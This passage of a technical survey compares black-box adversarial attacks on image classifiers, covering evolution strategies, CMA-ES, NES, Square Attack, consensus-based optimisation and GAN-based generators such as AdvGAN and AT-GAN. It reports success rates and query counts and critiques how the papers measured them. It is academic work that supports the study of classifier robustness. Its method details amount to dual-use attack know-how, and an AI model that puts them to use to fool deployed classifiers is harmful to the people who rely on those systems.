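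In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used this estimate in place of the true gradient in standard white-box attacks. With 50 patterns per step, each step takes 51 queries, including one to check for success, so 10,000 queries allow almost 200 steps.

Covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES) also learns which changes work well together. In each generation it draws candidates from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and covariance $\sigma^2 C$, ranks them and moves $m$ to a weighted average of the best. It then adjusts $C$ so that steps like the successful ones become more likely. If brightening two areas together has helped, later candidates will tend to brighten both. But for an image with 150,528 values, $C$ would have about 11.3 billion distinct entries. A diagonal version stores only one entry per value and ignores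 the links between values.

### The three strategies compared

*Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) tested all three on ImageNet classifiers. Each candidate was a colour pattern of 32 by 32 cells, each covering a block of 7 by 7 pixels in the photograph. This reduced the search from 150,528 numbers to 3,072. No value could change by more than 0.05, and each attack could make at most 10,000 queries. The fitness was the classifier's loss for the true class or, in targeted attacks, the logarithm of the target class's probability.

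| Attack | (1+1)-ES | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, untargeted | 80.2% (2,006) | 94.9% (829) | 100% (156) |
| Inception-v3, untargeted | 69.5% (3,127) | 86.9% (1,766) | 98.9% (451) |
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 70.7% (2,994) | 89.8% (1,496) | 99.9% (294) |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 6.2% (9,640) | 4.2% (9,702) | 77.1% (5,485) |

The numbers in brackets are mean queries over all attacks, with each failure counted as 10,000. Successful attacks on VGG-16 took an average of 38 queries with the (1+1)-ES and 156 with CMA-ES. This comparison favours the (1+1)-ES because it succeeded mainly on the easy images, while the CMA-ES average includes the hard ones.

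Many of the untargeted attacks hardly needed a search. Every algorithm had a median of three queries on VGG-16, so random starting noise was often enough. Qiu and colleagues used starting noise with a standard deviation of 1 and clipped it to the limit of 0.05, which puts about 96% of the values at the limit. The algorithms differed more under tighter limits. When no value could change by more than 0.01, CMA-ES still succeeded on 83.5% of the ResNet-50 images, NES on 35.7% and the (1+1)-ES on 22.1%.

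NES ran with a population of one in this test, which was a serious handicap. A gradient estimate from a single noise pattern is extremely rough, and there is no second pattern to help cancel out the part of the score common to both. In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026) gave NES 50 patterns per step, and its untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 failed on only 0.2% of images at the same limit and budget. The two experiments differ in other ways too, and Roith and colleagues warn against comparing their figures directly. Still, the low NES scores of 2021 are probably due more to the population size than to the method.

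Qiu and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES performed best because it used a true population, with 25 members, but they leave the question open. CMA-ES also learns a covariance matrix, which the other two algorithms do not, so the test cannot separate the effects of the two.

### Coarse grids and evolved shapes

The 32-by-32 pattern is an example of tiling, in which one number controls a whole block of pixels. GenAttack's coarser grid for ImageNet works similarly. Tiling rules out fine detail, but photographs seem to have many adversarial perturbations that don't need it.

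Under an $L_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon$, successful perturbations usually change almost every value by the full $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, so attackers can also restrict the search to these two values for each tile and colour channel. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud tested searches with and without this restriction against Inception-v3 in 2019. CMA-ES with freely chosen values needed a median of 259 queries and failed on 0.8% of images, while diagonal CMA-ES with only the two extreme values needed a median of 20 queries but failed on 2.3%.

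*Art-Attack* (Williams and Li, 2022) replaced the grid with transparent shapes, a technique from evolutionary art. Seven numbers describe a circle: two for its centre, one for its radius, three for its colour and one for its transparency. A rectangle takes eight numbers and a triangle ten. The attack paints all the shapes onto the photograph and then clips every value to within 0.05 of the original. With 100 circles it searches 700 numbers, fewer than a quarter of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

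The attack keeps only one solution at a time. A mutation picks one shape and either shifts some of its properties or replaces them with random ones. It may also change the order in which the shapes overlap. The classifier then scores the new picture with GenAttack's fitness function, and the attack keeps the picture only if it scores better than the old one. When several mutations in a row fail, the attack becomes more likely to replace properties with random ones, which helps it escape a local optimum.

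Williams and Li ran 900 targeted attacks on each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with up to 10,000 queries per attack. Attacks with five circles succeeded 54% to 59% of the time, and attacks with 100 circles succeeded 94% to 99% of the time. More circles also reduced the average number of queries, to between 893 and 1,089, even though they enlarged the search space. Adding triangles or rectangles tended to raise the number of queries. The circles had a maximum radius of about five pixels, while the other shapes could cover the whole image. Williams and Li therefore suspect that small local patches exploit the networks' weaknesses best.

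Williams and Li also report that even their worst setting beat GenAttack on all three networks, which puts GenAttack's success rate below 59%. GenAttack's developers had reported 96.5% on CIFAR-10 at the same limit of 0.05. They tested different networks, but Williams and Li also restricted GenAttack to a smooth 8-by-8 grid, which may have been too coarse for such small pictures. Williams and Li's own results are strong, but their margin over GenAttack may partly reflect this restriction.

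### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use even simpler shapes and no population. Their $L_\infty$ attack works as follows:

1. It covers the photograph with vertical stripes one pixel wide, changing each colour channel of each stripe by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.
2. It picks a square at a random position.
3. For each colour channel, it moves the whole square to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ from the original, again at random.
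4. It queries the classifier. If the margin between the true class and its strongest rival has shrunk, the square stays. Otherwise the attack discards it.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the label changes or the queries run out.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so the attack makes large, crude changes first and refines the result later. On a 224-by-224 image with a budget of 10,000 queries, the first squares are 50 pixels wide. They are about 35 pixels wide after 10 queries and 25 after 50, and by the end they are 3 pixels wide.

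Andriushchenko and colleagues call the method random search, but it has the same structure as a (1+1)-ES, and Roith and colleagues classify it as one. Each step mutates one parent to produce one child and keeps the better of the two. The method differs from the version that Qiu and colleagues tested mainly in its mutations, which change one area completely instead of adding normally distributed noise everywhere. Their size also follows a schedule instead of the success rate.

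Squares suit convolutional networks because the first layer of such a network examines the image through small windows. A perturbation has the greatest effect on a window when it fills it. With 36 pixels to change and windows of 3 by 3, a 6-by-6 square fills 16 overlapping windows. A strip of 3 by 12 pixels fills 10, and scattered pixels fill none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that squares, or shapes close to squares, always fill the most windows for a given area. The proof covers only the first layer, so they also tested variants of the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50:

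| What each mutation changes | Starting pattern | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels, independent signs | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Square, independent signs | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square, one sign per colour channel | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square, one sign per colour channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Every variant had a failure rate of 0.0%, including the one that changed scattered pixels. The (1+1)-ES of Qiu and colleagues, with the same limit, budget and type of network, failed on 29% of images. Both methods keep a single solution, so the large difference suggests that a good choice of mutation can make up for the lack of a population, at least in untargeted attacks. On VGG-16, the full Square Attack needed a median of one query, because the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

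### When the classifier returns only a label

A label-only attack has no scores to follow, so it starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original. The Boundary Attack, an early example, does this by a random walk along the decision boundary, which separates images that get the correct label from those that get another.

Tajima and Ono (2024), in *EvolBA*, replaced the random walk with a diagonal CMA-ES that searches all 150,528 values. They considered starting from random noise or from an image that combines the coarse structure of the original photograph with fine detail from a fractal, a pattern generated by a formula. If the classifier still labels the combined image correctly, they remove more of the photograph's detail and try again. The fractal requires no knowledge of the classifier's training data.

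A binary search then finds the boundary. It tests the midpoint between the starting image and the original, keeps the half that contains the boundary and repeats. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images.

From there, each generation has four stages:

1. The attack draws candidates around the current image and queries the label of each. The formula for the population size gives 39 candidates for 150,528 values.
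2. It combines their directions into one. Misclassified candidates count more the closer they are to the original. Candidates with the correct label count in reverse, so they steer the search away from the region they landed in.
3. It moves in the combined direction by the current distance to the original divided by the square root of the generation number. At a distance of 30 in generation 9, the step would be 10. If the new image gets the correct label, the attack halves the step until it gets a wrong one.
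4. Another binary search brings the image back towards the original. If it ends up farther away than before, the attack tries again with a shorter step.

One generation therefore takes about 50 queries or more. Because the search explores only the area around one image, it can get stuck on a perturbation that no small step improves. To escape, the attack can mix fractal detail into the current image and continue from there. Tajima and Ono report smaller perturbations than earlier methods on images that were difficult for those methods, and describe their results on other images as competitive.

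SparseEvo, from 2022, tackles a different label-only problem, changing as few pixels as possible. According to *RLGPA* (2026), it evolves masks that show which parts of the image may differ from the original. An older method, Pointwise, greedily restores values to their originals and keeps each restoration if the label stays wrong. Restoring one value at a time, it would need 150,528 queries for a single pass over a large photograph. A mutation or crossover of SparseEvo's masks can restore many pixels at once, and one query tests them all. *RLGPA* rates SparseEvo as strong against both convolutional networks and transformers, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches.

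Efficiency is still a weakness of evolutionary attacks. *MLA-CoE* (2026), which attacks classifiers that give an image several labels at once, lists the large number of queries and slow convergence among the limits of existing evolutionary attacks.

### Consensus-based optimisation

Roith and colleagues brought another population method to image attacks. In consensus-based optimisation (CBO), every candidate moves towards a weighted average of the whole population, the consensus point. For candidates $x_n$ with losses $f(x_n)$, where lower is better, this point is

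$$c = \frac{\sum_n x_n\, e^{-\alpha f(x_n)}}{\sum_n e^{-\alpha f(x_n)}}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly the weighting favors candidates with lower loss. If two candidates have losses of 1 and 2, the better one gets 73% of the weight at $\alpha = 1$ and more than 99.99% at $\alpha = 10$. The algorithm also adds random noise to each candidate, in an amount that grows with the candidate's distance from the consensus point. This makes the search wide for distant candidates, and the noise shrinks as the population converges.

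A small change turns CBO into something close to an evolution strategy. If all candidates jump straight to the consensus point and then spread out with the same amount of noise, only the point itself survives from one step to the next:

$$c_{\text{new}} = c + \sigma\, \frac{\sum_n e^{-\alpha f(c + \sigma\xi_n)}\, \xi_n}{\sum_n e^{-\alpha f(c + \sigma\xi_n)}}$$

This variant, called consensus hopping, uses a weighted sum of noise patterns, as NES does. NES weights each pattern by its fitness, while consensus hopping weights it by an exponential of its loss. Roith and colleagues proved that both approximately follow the gradient, with comparable errors, if the fitness function is smooth and there are infinitely many samples. In their experiments with 50 samples, the two performed almost identically.

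By contrast, the original CBO needed the fewest queries in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 but the most in targeted attacks on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 494 queries, compared with 840 for diagonal CMA-ES and 1,823 for NES, and none of the three ever failed. It also beat NES by a wide margin in untargeted attacks on ImageNet. In targeted ImageNet attacks against Inception-v3, with a budget of 100,000 queries, CBO failed on 3.5% of images and averaged 14,478 queries for its successes. NES failed on 1.7% and averaged 10,164. CMA-ES never failed and averaged 6,662, according to results that Roith and colleagues took from the 2019 study by Meunier, Atif and Teytaud.

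Roith and colleagues offer a possible reason. The consensus point is an average of several permitted perturbations, so it always lies between them and tends to drift towards the middle of the permitted range. Targeted adversarial images may occupy only a small region at the edge of that range, which NES can reach with its gradient steps.

### Seven optimisers with default settings

Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, compared a classical evolutionary algorithm with four versions of differential evolution (DE) and two other population methods, Grey Wolf and INFO. JADE, SADE and SHADE are forms of DE that adjust their own parameters. Every optimiser searched all the pixel values directly, with a population of 500 and up to 500 generations, or 250,000 evaluations. The objective rewarded a high loss for the true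 class and subtracted $\alpha$ times the squared size of the perturbation. These are the success rates for untargeted attacks at an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.1:

| Optimiser | CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0$ | CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.1$ | CIFAR-10, $\alpha=1$ | ImageNet, $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical evolutionary algorithm | 24.7% | 61.0% | 81.8% | 90% |
| DE | 28.6% | 59.7% | 49.4% | 80% |
| JADE | 27.3% | 50.6% | 53.2% | 80% |
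| SADE | 28.6% | 37.7% | 33.8% | 80% |
| SHADE | 26.0% | 40.3% | 57.1% | 80% |
| Grey Wolf | 1.3% | 32.5% | 64.9% | 90% |
| INFO | 26.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 50% |

The classical algorithm did best or tied for best in every column with a penalty, but the differences on ImageNet are small. All the ImageNet rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests a test set of about 20 photographs, so the gap between 80% and 90% would be two photographs.

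Without a penalty on the size of the perturbation, every success came at a count of 1. The paper describes this count as queries, but the results fit generations better. If the count is generations, all the successes came from the 500 random starting perturbations, and later generations added none. That would explain why six of the seven optimisers scored nearly the same without a penalty. Surprisingly, adding the penalty helped most of the optimisers succeed. Zarzecki and Arabas suggest that a moderate penalty steers the population towards smaller perturbations that still cross the decision boundary.

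GenAttack had a higher success rate on CIFAR-10 than any of the seven optimisers, even though its limit was half as large and it had the harder task of reaching a chosen class. The seven ran with their default settings and searched the full space, so their ranking is better evidence of how such defaults cope with thousands of dimensions than of which algorithm an attacker should choose.

### Do populations and crossover earn their cost?

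A population-based attack uses queries on candidates that it may soon discard. With 10,000 queries, a CMA-ES with 25 candidates per generation can update its distribution 400 times, whereas a (1+1)-ES can accept or reject 10,000 changes. To compensate, the population has to find better search directions or avoid local optima.

One argument for using a population is that a method with a single solution can get stuck in a local optimum. Zarzecki and Arabas ran a simple local search on the same images with many random seeds, and it ended at different perturbations of different quality, which shows that the problem has many local optima. But an attacker does not need the best perturbation, so getting stuck rarely matters if most local optima fool the classifier.

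Results for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, with a limit of 0.05 and 10,000 queries, support this objection. Roith and colleagues ran NES and CBO themselves and took the other figures from earlier papers. Each cell lists results for Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, in that order. The mean queries cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | Failure rates | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| NES, coarse grid | 1.6%, 0.2%, 0.1% | 1,388, 1,044, 729 |
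| CBO, coarse grid | 1.5%, 0.1%, 0.01% | 417, 250, 140 |
| CMA-ES, coarse grid | 0.8%, 0.0%, 0.1% | 630, 270, 219 |
| (1+1)-ES, coarse grid | 2.7%, 0.4%, 0.0% | 510, 218, 67 |
| CBO with square mutations | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 227, 96, 40 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 197, 73, 31 |

The (1+1)-ES in the table draws its noise from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces a very large step. It needed fewer queries than CMA-ES on all three networks, though it failed somewhat more often on two of them. The last two rows come closest to a direct test of whether keeping a population helps, because both attacks add random squares of the same kind. Square Attack kept one candidate and CBO kept ten, yet Square Attack needed fewer queries on average on all three networks and failed no more often on any of them. The comparison is imperfect because averaging several candidates also weakens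 the squares. But CBO had needed at least about twice as many queries with the earlier coarse grid, so changing the mutations helped it far more than its population did.

Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu (2021) reached a similar view in *EvoBA*, using a simple evolution strategy that changes few pixels. The strategy matched AutoZOOM, a more complex attack that estimates gradients. They describe even a completely random method as simple and efficient.

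Populations do better when successful perturbations are rare. In one-pixel attacks on ImageNet, Roith and colleagues found success rates of 7.1% to 15.4% for DE and 7.5% to 15.0% for CBO, depending on the network, but only 4.3% to 5.9% for the (1+1)-ES with Cauchy noise. Moving the pixel has erratic effects, so results at nearby positions do little to guide a single-solution search, while a population can test many positions at once. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) argue in *Sparse-RS* that random search is ideally suited to attacks on a few pixels, so a better mutation might narrow this gap too.

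The best evidence for CMA-ES comes from targeted attacks on large images. In a test by Qiu and colleagues, it succeeded on 77% of images, compared with 6% for the (1+1)-ES. Roith and colleagues note that the Cauchy version, which needs few queries in untargeted attacks, does poorly in targeted ones. Part of the advantage of CMA-ES may come from its covariance matrix rather than its use of a population.

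Crossover, the exchange of parts between two parents, has much weaker support. The (1+1)-ES, NES, CBO and Square Attack don't use it, and neither does CMA-ES, which averages its best candidates instead. The classical algorithm's lead in the test by Zarzecki and Arabas could come from its mutation or selection as easily as from any crossover. Su and colleagues tested crossover separately in their five-pixel attacks, and it made almost no difference.

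## How are GANs used to make adversarial images?

Attackers have used GANs to fool classifiers in two ways. In the first, the generator takes an existing photograph and outputs a perturbation for it, so the result stays close to an image whose class is known. In the second, the generator outputs a complete new image, so the attacker needs another way to ensure that a person would still see the intended class.

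### AdvGAN

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces AdvGAN, which makes adversarial images by adding perturbations to existing images. AdvGAN uses three networks. The generator $G$ takes an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$ of the same size. The discriminator $D$ learns to tell the altered image $x + G(x)$ from real images of the original's class. The target model $f$ classifies the altered image and stays fixed throughout.

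Training combines three losses, each averaged over the training images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1 - D(x + G(x))\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \ell_f(x + G(x),\, t), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0,\ \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$ is the usual GAN objective, with altered photographs in place of images made from random numbers. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the target model's loss for the class $t$ that the attacker wants. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$ penalises perturbations whose $L_2$ size exceeds a bound $c$. If $c$ is 2, a perturbation of size 1.5 costs nothing and one of size 3 adds 1 to the loss. The full objective is a weighted sum:

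$$\min_G \max_D \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

The weights matter because the terms conflict. With a very large $\alpha$, the generator would do best to change nothing, since an untouched photograph is perfectly realistic. With $\alpha$ at zero, only the size penalty would limit its changes. For $\ell_f$, Xiao and colleagues used a loss from Carlini and Wagner that equals the amount by which the highest-scoring other class exceeds $t$. This loss is zero once $t$ scores highest, so the other two terms can then improve the picture.

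The gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ has to pass through the target model to reach the generator, so training needs white-box access. After training, the generator no longer needs the target model, a setting that Xiao and colleagues call semi-whitebox. The generator made 1,000 adversarial images in less than 0.01 seconds, not counting training time, whereas an attack that optimised each image separately took over three hours.

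In this setting, AdvGAN made a Wide ResNet, a version of ResNet with wider layers, classify CIFAR-10 images as the attacker's chosen class in 99.3% of attacks. Each pixel value could change by at most 8 levels out of 255. In a test against Inception-v3, AdvGAN succeeded on all 100 photographs, and viewers found the altered versions about as realistic as the originals.

Xiao and colleagues also tested their method without the discriminator. On MNIST, with every pixel limited to a change of 0.3, the full method succeeded 98.3% of the time, compared with 91.1% without the discriminator. The rate fell to 86.2% when they also replaced the hinge with a penalty on perturbations of any size. The discriminator's effect is odd, because its purpose is to make the images realistic, and the paper does not explain it. The seven-point difference, on one easy dataset, could partly reflect how well each version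 was tuned.

### Attacking a model through a copy

Under black-box access, AdvGAN relies on a substitute model made by distillation, which means training one network to reproduce another's outputs. The attacker collects images that the black-box model $b$ did not train on, submits them, and trains a local copy $f$ to match the answers:

$$\min_f \ \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{H}\big(f(x),\, b(x)\big)$$

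Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the cross-entropy, which is small when the two outputs agree. In static distillation, the attacker trains the copy once and then trains the generator against it. Because the copy has learned only from ordinary images, it may agree with the black-box model on all of them and still behave quite differently on altered ones. The generator will then learn to exploit errors that only the copy makes.

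Dynamic distillation repairs the copy as training goes on, by alternating two steps:

1. Hold the copy fixed and train the generator and discriminator against it with the three losses above.
2. Submit the newly altered images to the black-box model, then train the copy to match its answers on them as well as on the original images.

If the generator has found a flaw that exists only in the copy, the second step removes it. The effect was large:

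| Attacked model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Success, static | Success, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 99.0% | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 99.2% | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 99.1% | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 92.4% | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.0% | 13.3% | 81.8% |

Static distillation did best on model C, probably because the local copy had model C's architecture. An attacker who knows nothing about the target would probably get results closer to those in the other rows.

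AdvGAN's black-box attack still depends partly on transferability, although Xiao and colleagues write that it does not. The generator learns from the copy of the target model, so its images have to transfer to the target itself. Dynamic distillation makes this more likely by keeping the two models alike in the region where the generator operates, but it also requires queries, since every round submits new images. Xiao and colleagues don't report the number of queries, which makes it hard to compare with the number an evolutionary attack needs.

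### AdvGAN against defended classifiers

Adversarially trained classifiers resisted AdvGAN well. These are the success rates against models with iterative adversarial training, which uses samples from a multi-step gradient attack. The optimisation attack is Carlini and Wagner's.

| Attacked model | Fast gradient sign | Optimisation attack | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 4.4% | 2.96% | 5.6% |
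| MNIST, model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| MNIST, model C | 1.6% | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 22.8% | 21.4% | 29.47% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 14.9% | 13.9% | 20.75% |

AdvGAN was ahead on four of the five. But Xiao and colleagues made the samples against an undefended model, with the attacker unaware of the defence, and then tested them on a defended one, so the table measures transfer. It gives little idea of what a generator could do if it trained against the defended model from the start. The CIFAR-10 rates may also include ordinary mistakes, because iterative adversarial training tends to lower a classifier's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

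A public contest on MNIST gives a better idea of AdvGAN's strength. The organisers had published an adversarially trained network. With white-box access, AdvGAN reduced the network's accuracy to 88.93%, while the multi-step gradient attack left it at 93.66% or more. AdvGAN came first in the black-box part of the contest, where it reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%. It therefore fooled the network on about 7% of the digits, including any that the network would have got wrong anyway. The paper's abstract says AdvGAN came first "with 92.76% accuracy", which is easy to misread as the attack's success rate.

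### AI-GAN

An AdvGAN generator targets only one class, so an attacker who wants to be able to target any of ten classes has to train ten generators. *AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) removed this restriction by giving the generator the target class as a second input, chosen at random during training.

Bai and colleagues also gave the discriminator two outputs, one to separate real images from altered ones and another to identify the true class. A separate attacker, used only during training, makes adversarial copies of the real photographs, and the discriminator is trained to classify these correctly as well. The generator is trained to make both the target model and the discriminator's classifier predict the chosen class. Bai and colleagues expected this to strengthen the attack and make training more stable. They also pre-trained the part of the generator that takes in the image.

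With white-box access during training and the same limits as AdvGAN, AI-GAN succeeded in 99.14% and 98.50% of attacks on two MNIST networks, and in 95.39% and 95.84% of attacks on a ResNet and a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a single AI-GAN generator had an average success rate of 87.76%. This result is more useful because AdvGAN would have needed 100 generators to do the same.

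It is less clear whether AI-GAN is the stronger attack on a single target. Bai and colleagues list AdvGAN at 99.3% on ResNet and 94.7% on Wide ResNet, but Xiao and colleagues reported the 99.3% for Wide ResNet, so the two columns seem to have been swapped. Either way, each method does better on one of the two networks.

The gains nearly vanish against defended classifiers. Bai and colleagues also made their samples on undefended models. Between 9.57% and 13.12% of AI-GAN's images fooled the four networks defended with iterative adversarial training. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard white-box attack that takes many small gradient steps and returns to the permitted range after each, did better on two of the four and trailed by 0.04 percentage points on a third. Bai and colleagues also reported a success rate of about 9% for AdvGAN on the two defended CIFAR-10 networks, while Xiao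 and colleagues had found 29% and 21%. The two groups' results differ by a factor of two or three for the same attack, the same limit and the same kind of defence, so rates from different papers are a poor basis for ranking attacks.

### Searching a GAN's latent space

A generator that makes whole images can reach changes that no small perturbation allows, such as a thicker pen stroke or a narrower building. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a GAN on ordinary images and left it unchanged. They then trained a second network, the inverter $I$, to run the generator backwards: given an image $x$, it returns a latent vector $I(x)$ from which the generator approximately rebuilds $x$. The adversarial image comes from the nearest latent vector that changes the classifier's answer:

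$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{z} \|z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(z)) \neq f(x)$$

The search draws 5,000 random vectors close to $I(x)$, turns each into an image and queries the classifier. If none of the images changes the label, it widens the range by 0.01 and draws again. Because the search needs only labels, it works even on random forests, which are collections of decision trees and have no gradients.

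The method also needs a very large number of queries. On MNIST, the adversarial vectors for LeNet lay at an average distance of 1.61. At 0.01 per step, that takes roughly 160 steps, or 800,000 queries for one digit. A second version, which starts with a wide range and narrows it, ran about four times as fast. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries (2022)* later adapted the idea to StyleGAN2, which generates realistic high-resolution photographs, aiming to use far fewer queries. Evolutionary algorithms can also search a latent space.

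Zhao and colleagues report no success rate, because their search continues until it finds an adversarial image. They instead measured how far the search had to go. The distance averaged 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet with 98.71% accuracy. Across 80 MNIST classifiers, fooling the more accurate ones generally required larger changes.

That pattern is a problem for the method, because a larger change is more likely to turn the image into something else, in which case the classifier is right. Some of the paper's examples look doubtful. To turn a "church" into a "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and in some cases changed a tree into a tower. Zhao and colleagues say they implicitly assume that the true class stays the same. They say this holds for small latent changes, but acknowledge that large ones sometimes produced images that seemed to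 belong to another class. In their small human study, participants were asked whether the altered digits looked handwritten and which was closer to the original, but not which digit they saw.

### Asking people what the image shows

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) made unrestricted adversarial examples without using an original photograph.

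Their generator is an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), which takes a class $y$ along with the random vector $z$, so the attacker can ask for a "seven". A helper network $c$, trained alongside the discriminator, predicts the class of each image and teaches the generator to respect the request. After training, the attack picks a random starting vector $z^0$ and adjusts $z$ by following gradients, with white-box access to the target $f$. It minimises $\mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_2$, where

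$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid G(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\ 0\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c(y_{\text{source}} \mid G(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

$\mathcal{L}_0$ pushes the target model's prediction towards the wrong class. $\mathcal{L}_1$ penalizes each of the $m$ coordinates of $z$ for moving more than $\epsilon$ from its starting value. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a move of 0.08 adds no penalty, and a move of 0.3 adds 0.2 before averaging. Without this term, every run for a given class might end at the same image. $\mathcal{L}_2$ pushes the helper network's prediction towards the source class. This assumes that the helper does not share the target model's mistakes. A variant of the attack also adds a little noise to the generated image.

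None of these terms guarantees that a "seven" still looks like one, so Song and colleagues showed every image to five paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers could choose any class or reject the image, and the majority decided. The majority vote was correct for 99.6% of real MNIST digits.

The first targets were two certified defences, classifiers that come with a proof that no perturbation below a given size can change their answer on certain images. For one of them, the proof implied that no attack with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.1 could succeed on more than 5.8% of digits. Song and colleagues reported a success rate of 88.8% against it, and 86.6% against the other. All the images fooled the classifier by design, so the success rate is the share that people assigned to the intended digit. For the digit "1", the rates were only 57.3% and 48.3%.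 Song and colleagues note that the proofs still hold, because they cover only small changes to existing images and these images were not made that way.

Next came targeted attacks on adversarially trained networks for MNIST, for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and for CelebA (faces of celebrities, which the networks sorted into male and female):

| Adversarially trained network | Perturbation attack | Song, no added noise | Song, added noise |
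|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The perturbation attacks were untargeted, which made their task easier, but the perturbations had to stay within a size limit. The results show that adversarial training worked as intended against perturbations within this limit but did not protect against images outside it.

The images did not transfer very well to other classifiers. Song and colleagues tested this with the MNIST samples that people had confirmed. Without added noise, an ordinary ResNet labelled 92.7% of them correctly, and a network with the original target's architecture, trained without adversarial samples, labelled 95.1% correctly. Adding noise reduced these figures to 73.8% and 78.3%. Most of the samples evidently exploited weaknesses specific to the network they were made for.

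Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) gave the attacker finer control by changing the inputs that govern style and random detail in a modern generator. They too relied on human evaluation and reported that their images could get past certified defences.

### Generators that make only adversarial images

Song and colleagues' method requires a separate search for each image. *AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) instead trains the generator to produce adversarial images directly, so that any random vector should yield one.

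Training has two stages. The first produces an ordinary class-conditional GAN, much like the one that Song and colleagues used. In the second, Wang and colleagues copy its generator and train the copy, $G_{\text{attack}}$, against the target model, while the original, $G_{\text{orig}}$, stays fixed as a reference. The discriminator plays no further part. The loss is $\alpha L_a + \beta L_d$, with

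$$L_a = \mathbb{E}_z\, \mathcal{H}\big(f(G_{\text{attack}}(z, y)),\, y_t\big), \qquad L_d = \mathbb{E}_z\, \big\|G_{\text{orig}}(z, y) + \rho - G_{\text{attack}}(z, y)\big\|_2$$

$L_a$ rewards images that the target model misclassifies as $y_t$. $L_d$ keeps each image close to the one that the original generator makes from the same vector, allowing for some random noise $\rho$. If the original generator makes a clear "four", the copy has to make a similar image that the classifier gets wrong.

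The success rates were high, even on networks with iterative adversarial training. For MNIST, Wang and colleagues compared AT-GAN with PGD and with the latent search of Song and colleagues on four such networks:

| Network | PGD | Latent search | AT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.9% | 84.6% | 91.4% |
| Model B | 36.2% | 80.7% | 95.6% |
| Model C | 9.6% | 87.8% | 90.0% |
| Model D | 81.1% | 44.5% | 99.7% |

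Success rates against this defence were between 91.6% and 93.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and between 97.8% and 99.6% on CelebA. Generating a thousand images took 0.2 seconds, compared with at least two and a half minutes for the latent search. On undefended MNIST networks, PGD was slightly better in three of four cases.

Wang and colleagues' check that the images kept their true class is much weaker than Song and colleagues'. They relied on $L_d$, a penalty with no fixed limit, and on looking at sample images, some of which they themselves marked as unrealistic. They also note that the adversarial images differ in shape from those of the original generator. A "four" that had truly become a "nine" would count as a successful attack.

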